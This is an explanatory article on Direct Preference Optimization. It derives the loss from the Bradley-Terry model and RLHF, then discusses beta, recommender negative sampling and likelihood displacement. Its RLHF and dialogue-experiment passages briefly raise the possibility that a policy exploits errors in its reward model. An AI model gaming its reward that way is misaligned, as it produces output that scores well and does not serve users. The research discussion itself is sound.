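# Direct Preference Optimization and its use in ranking and recommendation

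## Preference data, reward models and recommender systems

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a model on comparisons. Each training example contains an input, a preferred output and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for language models, as a simpler way to get a result that had previously required a separate scoring model and reinforcement learning. Researchers have since adapted its loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) to rank several answers at once and to train recommender systems, which pick films, songs or short videos for each user. Language-model training and recommendation both use a statistical model of choice that dates back to 1929, but they apply it to very different data.

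### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of an input x, a preferred output y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected output y_l (l for "loser"). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 such pairs for summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips on his first ever date, a bicycle ride to the beach the next day. One model's summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and includes his question about what to bring. Another model's summary mentions that this is his first date ever and that he is nervous. Labelers had to pick the summary that better conveys the post to someone who cannot read it. If a labeler picks the second summary, then x is the post, y_w is the second summary and y_l is the first.

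Suppose a user has watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, and then watches *The Matrix*. The viewing history is x and *The Matrix* is y_w. The record contains no y_l, so the engineer has to choose one from the films this user has not watched, such as *Notting Hill*. The result has the same form as the Reddit pair, although the user never rejected *Notting Hill*.

### From scores to choices

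To learn from pairs one needs a rule that connects the quality of two options with the chance that a person picks one over the other. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score r and lets only the difference count:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function σ to turn the difference between two scores into the probability that the first item beats the second. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If summary a has score 2 and summary b has score 1, then P(a beats b) = σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

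Adding a constant c to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, because (r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b). Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. For outputs that answer a prompt, the constant can differ between prompts, since the model only compares answers to the same prompt. Comparisons therefore cannot determine how good an answer is in absolute terms, and the derivation of DPO uses this fact.

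Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For a single pair, this means minimizing −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). This loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives a condition for a solution to exist: for every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other. If an option wins every comparison, raising its score always fits the data slightly better, so no finite score is best. Preference data can easily violate the condition because a labeler may see a given pair of answers only once.

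The Bradley-Terry model also assumes a consistent order, so it cannot represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, where a usually beats b, b usually beats c and c usually beats a. Fang and colleagues describe this restriction by counting free parameters. The model uses n − 1 parameters to describe the n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities among n options, which for ten films means 9 parameters for 45 probabilities.

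The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea from pairs to whole rankings, by treating a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best item from the full set, with probability proportional to e^r, then picks the best of what remains, and continues until one item is left. Take three films with scores 2, 1 and 0, for which e^r is 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The chance of ranking them in that order is

7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) × 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

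With two items, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. If only the top item is known and the rest are unordered, only the first factor applies, which is 0.67 in this example. Recommendation data often take this form, with one chosen item and many others.

A well-known weakness of Plackett-Luce is its assumption that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. Economists illustrate the problem with a commuter who takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. If an identical blue bus is added, the model wrongly predicts that the commuter will take the car only a third of the time. It can make the same error in catalogues with many sequels and near-duplicates.

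### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

DPO was meant to shorten reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors as labelers. RLHF has three stages.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers that labelers have written to prompts. InstructGPT's SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. Like any language model, the fine-tuned model is a policy, written π(y|x), which is a probability distribution over possible outputs y given the input x.

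In the next stage, the labelers compare answers, and the researchers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r(x, y). For about 33,000 prompts, the labelers ranked between four and nine answers each, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss given above, averaged over the pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. They then kept each prompt's pairs together in one training step. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, so they chose the constant that gave the labelers' own demonstrations an average score of 0.

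Human preferences of this sort are noisy. Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models picked the labeler's choice 72.4% of the time for labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% for labelers left out of training. A reward model's single score therefore predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. In principle, a predictor could do better. If labelers choose independently with the same underlying probabilities, 72.6% agreement is compatible with a predictor that is right up to 84% of the time, because it can always pick the more likely choice, while a second labeler sometimes picks the less likely one.

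The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Left alone, this would push the policy towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT:

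maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In symbols,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β (beta) sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

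β sets how heavily a policy is penalized for diverging from the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards 2 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, for an average reward of 1.5. A policy that gives the better answer 90% of the time has an average reward of 1.9, and its divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2) = 0.37. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04, which leaves a total of 1.86, so the new policy is better than the reference. With β = 2 the penalty is 0.74 and the total falls to 1.16, below the reference policy's 1.5.

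According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model saw in training, where that model's scores can be trusted to some extent. The procedure works well; labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But it is cumbersome because it involves training several large networks and generating new text throughout the last stage, and Rafailov and colleagues say it is often unstable. DPO keeps the preference pairs, the reference policy and β, but replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning with a single loss on the policy.

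### What a recommender learns from

A recommender uses data about a user to score the items in a catalogue, then shows the few that score highest. Some systems have explicit feedback such as star ratings, but most have to rely on implicit feedback such as clicks, views and purchases, which users don't intend as opinions.

In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a recommender for television shows from viewing records alone, and the difficulties they described still apply. The records contain no dislikes. Someone who did not watch a show may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been out that evening. Positive records are unreliable too, because a purchase may be a gift and a viewer may have fallen asleep with the television on. More viewing does not mean a stronger preference, since a person may watch a favourite film once and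 a tolerable series every week.

Their remedy was to treat every unwatched show as a weak "no". An unwatched show received a confidence weight of 1, and a show the user had watched twice received a weight of 81. The loss then had a term for every combination of user and show, easily a few billion in total. Computing the sum was manageable only because squared-error loss permits an algebraic shortcut, which other losses lack. Catalogues and user bases can run into the millions, and *Negative Sampling in Recommendation*, a survey by Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), describes training on the whole catalogue as computationally prohibitive.

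For each item the user chose, the training program usually samples one or a few items the user did not choose and treats them as rejected. These items are called negatives. Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a recommender loss from 2009, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the chosen item and the negative, so recommender research had a pairwise loss of this form long before DPO.

Negative sampling is a research field of its own. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) sorts existing methods into random, popularity-based and hard sampling. Random sampling takes little compute, but most of the items it draws are irrelevant to the user and teach the model little, because it already ranks them below the items the user likes. Popularity-based sampling draws well-known items more often, on the assumption that the user has probably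 seen them and passed them over. Hard sampling picks items that the current model scores high, where a correction would change the ranking most.

Hard negatives are risky because an item that the model scores high for a user is quite likely one the user would enjoy. If so, it is a false negative, and training on it pushes the model in the wrong direction. *SAHC-NS* (2026) adds that the risk depends on the pool the negatives are sampled from. If the pool already consists of difficult items, taking the highest-scoring ones makes false negatives more likely. In an easy pool, the same rule may still produce negatives that are too easy to be useful.

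### A comparison and a click

A labeler's comparison of two answers and a user's click are different kinds of evidence. The labeler has read both answers, knows the criterion and says which is better. The user was not asked to compare anything, and may never have seen the item that the training program treats as rejected. However, clicks cost nothing to collect and come from the people the system serves, whereas InstructGPT's labelers mostly judged answers to other people's prompts.

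In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) measured how well clicks reflect relevance judgments. They tracked the eye movements of students searching with Google and had separate judges rank the same results by relevance. The students tended to click links near the top of the page. When they clicked only one of the top two links, they chose the first in 19 of 20 cases where the judges considered it more relevant, and in 5 of 7 cases where the judges considered it less relevant. These counts are small, but the researchers found the same bias in a further test where they secretly swapped the top two results.

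Clicks were much more reliable as comparisons. If a user skips a link and clicks one further down, we can infer that they prefer the clicked link. These inferred preferences agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The inference works because people read the page roughly from top to bottom, so the user had probably looked at the skipped link and decided against it. The 80.8% figure does not carry over to negatives drawn at random from a catalogue, because the user may never have seen those items.

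### Measuring a recommender

Researchers commonly test a recommender by hiding the last item in each user's history and checking where the model ranks it among a set of candidates. Hit Ratio@1 is the share of test cases in which the hidden item ranks first. If it ranks first for 400 of 1,000 users, the value is 0.40, regardless of where it ranks for the other 600.

NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) takes an item's position into account. It divides the value of the item at position k by log₂(k + 1), adds up the results over the list, and divides that sum by the sum for a perfect ordering. With a single relevant item, NDCG is 1 if the item is ranked first, 0.63 if second, 0.50 if third and 0.29 if tenth, so dropping one place near the top lowers the score far more than dropping one place further down.

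Both measures depend on the candidate set. Random guessing gives a Hit Ratio@1 of 0.05 with 20 candidates and almost zero with a million, so results from different candidate sets are not directly comparable. The test data also have the same defect as the training data. If the model's top choice is a film the user would have loved but never came across, both measures count it as an error.

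## How DPO turns a reward model into a loss on the policy

The reinforcement learning problem in RLHF has an exact solution in theory, which expresses the best policy in terms of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted that expression for the reward model in the Bradley-Terry loss. Minimizing the loss trains the policy directly.

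### The best policy for a given reward

Fix one prompt x. The penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Both sums average over answers drawn from π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Now take out a factor of −β and write r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β). The reward moves inside the logarithm:

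J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] ).

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets. The obstacle is that the bracketed expression is not a probability distribution, because its values over all answers do not generally add up to 1. Dividing by their total solves the problem. The total has the name partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

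The rescaled expression is a proper distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) does not depend on π, so the choice of policy affects only the divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at π = π*, so π* is the best policy, and the objective's maximum value is β · log Z(x).

The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x). In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with rewards 2 and 1, setting β = 2 gives multipliers of 2.72 and 1.65 and a Z(x) of 2.18, so the best policy gives the better answer 62% of the time. Its objective value is 1.56, compared with 1.5 for the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the multipliers are e^20 and e^10, so the best policy gives the better answer 99.995% of the time and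 its objective value is 1.93.

The formula for π* appeared before 2023 in work that Rafailov and colleagues cite, including a 2007 paper on reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression. But it is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word pieces from which a language model builds text), there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens.

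### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The log-ratio is easy to compute. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so one pass of the answer through each model is enough. The term β · log Z(x) is as intractable as before, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in the difference this term cancels:

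r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

In the example with β = 2, the log-ratio term is 0.438 for the better answer and −0.562 for the worse one, and β · log Z(x) is 1.562. Adding 1.562 to each recovers the rewards of 2 and 1. Without it, both rewards are lower by 1.562, but their difference is still 1.

The partition function Z(x) cancels only because both answers respond to the same prompt x. If a labeler compared answers to two different prompts, the formula would still contain two different partition functions. Z(x) also cancels in the Plackett-Luce model, which handles rankings of several answers to one prompt.

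### The loss

Substituting the reward difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of the observed preference in terms of π* and π_ref alone. The best policy π* is unknown, so DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place, where θ stands for the network's weights, and fits the weights by maximum likelihood, as in reward modelling. The loss is

L(θ) = −average of log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ),

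with the average running over all preference pairs.

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.04. After some training, the policy gives each of them 0.03. With β = 0.1, the parts of the loss have these values:

| Part of the loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the preferred answer | log(0.03 / 0.02) | 0.405 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected answer | log(0.03 / 0.04) | −0.288 |
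| Implicit reward of the preferred answer | 0.1 × 0.405 | 0.0405 |
| Implicit reward of the rejected answer | 0.1 × (−0.288) | −0.0288 |
| Margin between the implicit rewards | 0.1 × log 2 | 0.0693 |
| Predicted preference | σ(0.0693) | 0.517 |
| Loss | −log σ(0.0693) | 0.659 |

Before training, the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, shifting the odds between the two answers from 1:2 to 1:1 lowers the loss by only 0.034. To predict the preference with 90% confidence, the policy would have to multiply the odds by 9^10, about 3.5 billion. If the answers started with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04, the rejected answer's probability would have to fall below one in a billion. Such factors are less extreme than they look, because real answers are long and individually very improbable.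 Changing the odds between two 100-token answers by a factor of 22,000 takes an average change of about 5% in each token's probability.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe DPO as ordinary logistic classification. The input is a prompt with two answers, the label is the answer that won, and σ of the margin is the predicted probability. Unusually, the classifier compares probability ratios rather than probabilities, so it predicts a win for y_w whenever the policy has raised the odds of y_w against y_l above their level in the reference policy.

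A prediction can therefore be correct even when the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. In the example, probabilities of 0.025 for the preferred answer and 0.04 for the rejected one would also give a positive margin. Probabilities of 0.01 for both answers would give the same loss as 0.03 for both, even though the preferred answer would be half as likely as it was before training.

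### Which rewards a policy can represent

DPO limits itself to rewards of the form β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). This looks like a restriction, since a separate reward model can output any number at all. Rafailov and colleagues prove that nothing relevant is lost. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f.

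This definition sorts all reward functions into classes. In the example with two answers, the rewards (2, 1), (102, 101) and (0.438, −0.562) belong to the same class.

Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences (Lemma 1 in the DPO paper, a familiar result) and have the same best policy (Lemma 2). Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) in the formula for π* by exp(f(x)/β), so the two factors cancel. Preference data therefore cannot distinguish between equivalent rewards, but this does not matter for finding the best policy, because they all lead to the same one.

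Every class also contains a reward that DPO can represent (Theorem 1), provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every answer a probability above zero. Subtracting β · log Z(x) from any reward in the class produces this reward. The subtraction changes the reward only by a function of x, so the result stays in the class, and by the formula for the reward it equals β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). For the rewards 2 and 1 with β = 2, the results are 0.438 and −0.562.

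Each class contains only one implicit reward. Suppose two policies π and π′ had implicit rewards that differed by f(x). Then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) · exp(f(x)/β) for every answer y. Since each policy's probabilities sum to 1, exp(f(x)/β) must be 1, so f(x) must be 0. This requirement fixes the constant for each prompt that the Bradley-Terry model leaves arbitrary.

These results give a precise meaning to the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". For any policy π, we can treat β · log(π/π_ref) as a reward. In the formula for the best policy, exp(r/β) is then π/π_ref, multiplying it by π_ref gives π, and Z(x) is 1. So π is already the best policy for its own implicit reward. However, this reward depends on π_ref and β as well as π. If π_ref is the same as π, the implicit reward is zero for every answer, and doubling β doubles all the implicit rewards without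 changing the text the model generates.

The theorem does not imply that the implicit reward is accurate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with an explicit reward model, which uses an added linear layer to turn the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a score. The researchers used the same starting models, data and Bradley-Terry loss for both kinds, so only the way of computing the reward differed. After training on a general preference dataset with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit kind performed worse than the explicit kind when the test answers had been paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, it performed as well or better. The researchers attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on the particular tokens in an answer. Training can raise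 the reward of one answer while leaving the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lowering it.

A policy with an accurate implicit reward can also be bad at generating correct answers. In another test, Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on descriptions of graphs. The preferred answer was always a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected answer was an ordering of the points that did not form one. On new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the correct answer 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, yet the policy generated no correct cycles. This is possible because, under the formula with β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 requires only that the odds of a correct answer against an incorrect one rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, from their value under the reference policy. If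 the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy can rank answers well and still almost never produce a correct one.

### What the derivation assumes

Minimizing the DPO loss leads to the same policy as reward modelling followed by perfect reinforcement learning if the following conditions hold.

- People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues express this as a condition on triangles of answers. Write each preference rate as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Going round any three answers, from a to b, b to c and c back to a, the log-odds must add up to zero. If people prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time, they must prefer a to c 88% of the time. A rate of 80% would violate the condition even though the order a, b, c is perfectly consistent, and a larger network would not remove the error.
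- Every reward is finite, so no answer beats another with certainty.
- The reference policy gives every answer some probability, however small, and β is positive. Otherwise the log-ratio may be undefined.
- The policy can represent any distribution over answers. The solution π* comes from a search over all distributions, but a network can produce only those that some setting of its weights allows. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO otherwise finds the closest fit to the true reward among the implicit rewards that the network can express, and that the result depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.
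- The data contain enough comparisons to determine the reward differences, and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

Theorem 1 applies to distributions in general. It does not guarantee that a neural network policy can represent the required distribution, although it is sometimes read that way.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose the further condition that the best policy, π*, must give the preferred answer the higher probability. The algebra above does not need this condition, because the formula for the reward difference holds whichever answer π* favours. Their argument does show that if the reference policy favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the optimum of the RLHF objective does too.

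### The gradient

Training changes the weights in small steps against the gradient of the loss. Write u for the margin, the implicit reward of y_w minus that of y_l. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference policy does not change during training, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of u:

∇u = β · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ].

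Multiplying the two and writing r̂ for the implicit reward gives

∇L = −β · average of σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ].

The expression in square brackets is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make y_w more likely and y_l less likely. The σ term is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much each pair counts. If the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order by 2 points, the weight is σ(2) = 0.88. If they put it in the right order by 2 points, the weight is σ(−2) = 0.12. At a margin of zero it is 0.5. (The derivation in the appendix of the DPO paper swaps the two answers inside σ and ends with a weight that grows when the order is right. The version in the main text is the correct one.)

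In the worked example, the weight is σ(−0.069) = 0.483, so the pair still counts almost as much as it did at the start of training. With β = 0.1, the weight changes appreciably only once the log-ratios of the two answers differ by about 10. The weight also does not reflect how well the reference policy ordered the pair, so every pair starts at 0.5, even when the reference policy already gave the preferred answer a much higher probability.

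The weight matters because a logarithm has no lower limit. Without the weight, an objective that raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x) could always improve by making the rejected answer less likely. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted method of this kind, called unlikelihood training, on Reddit posts, and it produced summaries that degenerated into the word "when" repeated dozens of times. In DPO, the weight shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so pairs the policy has already learned have little further influence.

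### The role of β

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the constant β is the coefficient of the KL penalty in the RLHF objective but multiplies the difference in log-ratios in the DPO loss. These two roles have led to descriptions of β that seem contradictory. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that a large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy and a small one lets it move away. *SP^2DPO* (2026) associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller values with tighter anchoring to the reference policy. Both descriptions are right, because the first concerns where the policy ends up after training and the second concerns how fast it moves during training.

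The formula for π* implies that the log-odds between two answers under the best policy equal their log-odds under the reference policy plus the reward difference divided by β. For a reward difference of 1, β = 1 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, and β = 0.1 multiplies them by e^10, or about 22,000. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which is the purpose of the KL penalty.

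β affects how fast the policy moves because it is a factor in the gradient. At the first step every margin is zero, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the difference in log-ratios is −β/2, so halving β halves the first step, at least with plain gradient descent. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) tested β's overall effect by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain stochastic gradient descent and the same learning rate throughout. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%, but the final distance from the reference policy rose and then fell as β increased. The policy hardly moved at β = 0.0005, and the KL divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

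Kruzhilov explains the pattern by assuming that learning on a pair effectively stops once the derivative falls below some small tolerance τ. The difference in log-ratios then ends up at

(1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, the derivative is too small from the start and the policy stays where it is. The policy moves farthest from the reference policy when β is about 4.6τ, which was roughly 0.003 in these runs. Above that value, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, and common settings such as 0.1 would be well within this range. However, the value at which the distance peaks depends on the learning rate and the length of training, and popular optimizers such as AdamW partly hide the effect because they rescale the gradients.

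Loss values from runs with different β are not comparable, because β only multiplies the difference in log-ratios. A difference of 10 with β = 0.1 and a difference of 1 with β = 1 both give a loss of 0.31, even though the first policy has moved ten times as far from the reference model.

β has no effect on the best policy when one of two answers always wins, a case considered in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). The Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite reward difference, which stays infinite when divided by β. The best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however strong the penalty. In a small dataset, one answer can easily win every comparison by chance. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, it will win three comparisons out of three about half the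 time (0.8³ = 0.51).

RLHF has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less in practice, because reward models never reach infinite rewards and this imperfect fit helps keep the policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model to provide that protection, so the main limits on how far the policy moves are the shrinking gradient and the decision to stop training.

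### Training step by step

The full procedure starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning.

1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and have labelers choose the better one.
2. Make two copies of the fine-tuned model. One is the reference policy and stays frozen, and the other is the policy to train.
3. For a batch of pairs, compute the log-probability of both answers under both models, which gives four numbers per pair.
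4. Calculate the loss from these numbers and adjust the policy's weights along the negative gradient.
5. Repeat with further batches.

Lambert's code for the loss is four lines long. For both the policy and the reference policy, it subtracts the rejected answer's log-probability from the preferred answer's. It then subtracts the reference policy's difference from the policy's, multiplies the result by β and applies −log σ. Since the reference policy never changes, a program can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, with 64 pairs per batch and a learning rate that rose from 0 to 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps.

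Most users of DPO download an existing preference dataset instead of sampling and labelling answers themselves, so the answers come from some other model. Rafailov and colleagues use that model as the reference policy if it is available. Otherwise, they fine-tune a model on the preferred answers alone, by maximizing the average of log π(y_w|x), and use the result as both the reference policy and the starting point for DPO training. This brings the reference policy closer to the model that wrote the answers. They did this for 170,000 Anthropic dialogues, whose answers came from a language model they could not identify.

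PPO needs a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect, in addition to the policy, the reference policy and the reward model (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Rafailov and colleagues relate the critic to the partition function, Z(x). Subtracting β · log Z(x) from the reward does not change which policy is best, but without such a baseline the estimated gradients can vary so much from sample to sample that learning becomes unstable. PPO has to learn the baseline, which can be difficult. DPO needs no baseline because the implicit reward already has β · log Z(x) subtracted.

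DPO also generates no text during training. This saves a great deal of computation but limits DPO to learning from the answers already in the dataset. If the policy begins to favour answers unlike any of these, there are no new comparisons to show whether people would like the new answers.

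## What experiments and later theory show about DPO in language models

In 2023, DPO did at least as well as PPO in every comparison that Rafailov and colleagues ran. Later researchers measured the probability of the preferred answers, which those tests left out, and found that it often falls during training. They have also compared DPO with newer forms of reinforcement learning, with mixed results.

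### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues knew the true reward in only one of their three tasks. For that task, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews, then gave it the opening of a review to continue in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and the continuation it rated more positive in each pair counted as preferred. Because they knew the reward, they could measure both parts of the RLHF objective.

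The comparison took 22 training runs, which varied how closely the policy had to stay to the reference, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and a target divergence between 3 and 12 for PPO. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence. PPO earned less reward even when it trained on the classifier's scores, while DPO trained only on the preference pairs. The two methods are supposed to maximize the same objective, so DPO optimized it better in this test.

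For summaries of Reddit posts, DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, which removes randomness. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could drop to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve on the starting model, which suggests that the gain came from the contrast with the rejected ones.

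The researchers also tested the two summarizers on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. DPO still did better than PPO on this unfamiliar text, with a win rate of 0.36 against the published summaries compared with PPO's 0.26, although both models lost most of the comparisons.

To check GPT-4's judgments, the researchers asked people to compare DPO summaries directly with PPO summaries. People chose the DPO summary in 58% of 272 responses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 64% if the responses were independent. GPT-4's choices in the same comparison depended on the wording of its prompt. It chose DPO 47% of the time when told to judge only which summary better covered the important information, and 54% when told to consider conciseness too. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because it agreed better with human judgments.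 The seven-point difference between the prompts is larger than the four-point gap between DPO and PPO in the main test.

The third task was dialogue, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred answers in the test data. The researchers could not make a useful comparison with PPO, because the publicly available PPO model they tried did no better than an untuned base model. In place of PPO, they sampled 128 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this computationally demanding method.

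These experiments do not show how DPO compares with reinforcement learning in models larger than 6 billion parameters, or on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics. They also left open whether long training harms the model. In dialogue, the win rate fell slightly late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues asked whether the policy had begun to exploit errors in its implicit reward.

### Preferred answers that become less likely

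In the earlier worked example, the preferred answer started at a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer at 0.04. Moving both to 0.01 gives the same margin, and so the same loss, as moving both to 0.03:

0.1 × [ log(0.01/0.02) − log(0.01/0.04) ] = 0.1 × log 2 = 0.0693.

But at 0.01 the preferred answer has become less likely. Together the two answers have lost 0.04 of probability to other answers, and the pair contains no information about whether those other answers are any good.

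In real training runs, DPO can make the chosen answers less likely, an effect usually called likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared answers in a test set before and after DPO and found that the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers had dropped sharply. Lambert shows a run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin between chosen and rejected answers widens while the log-probabilities of the chosen answers drift down.

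A drop in the winning answer's probability can be correct. The optimal policy gives an answer more probability than the reference policy does only if the answer's reward exceeds β · log Z(x), a kind of average reward for the reference policy's answers to that prompt. When a labeler picks the better of two poor answers, perfect reinforcement learning would also make the winner less likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a related rule for a single training step: DPO raises an answer's probability if the answer wins its comparisons more often than expected from the current policy's implicit rewards, and lowers it otherwise.

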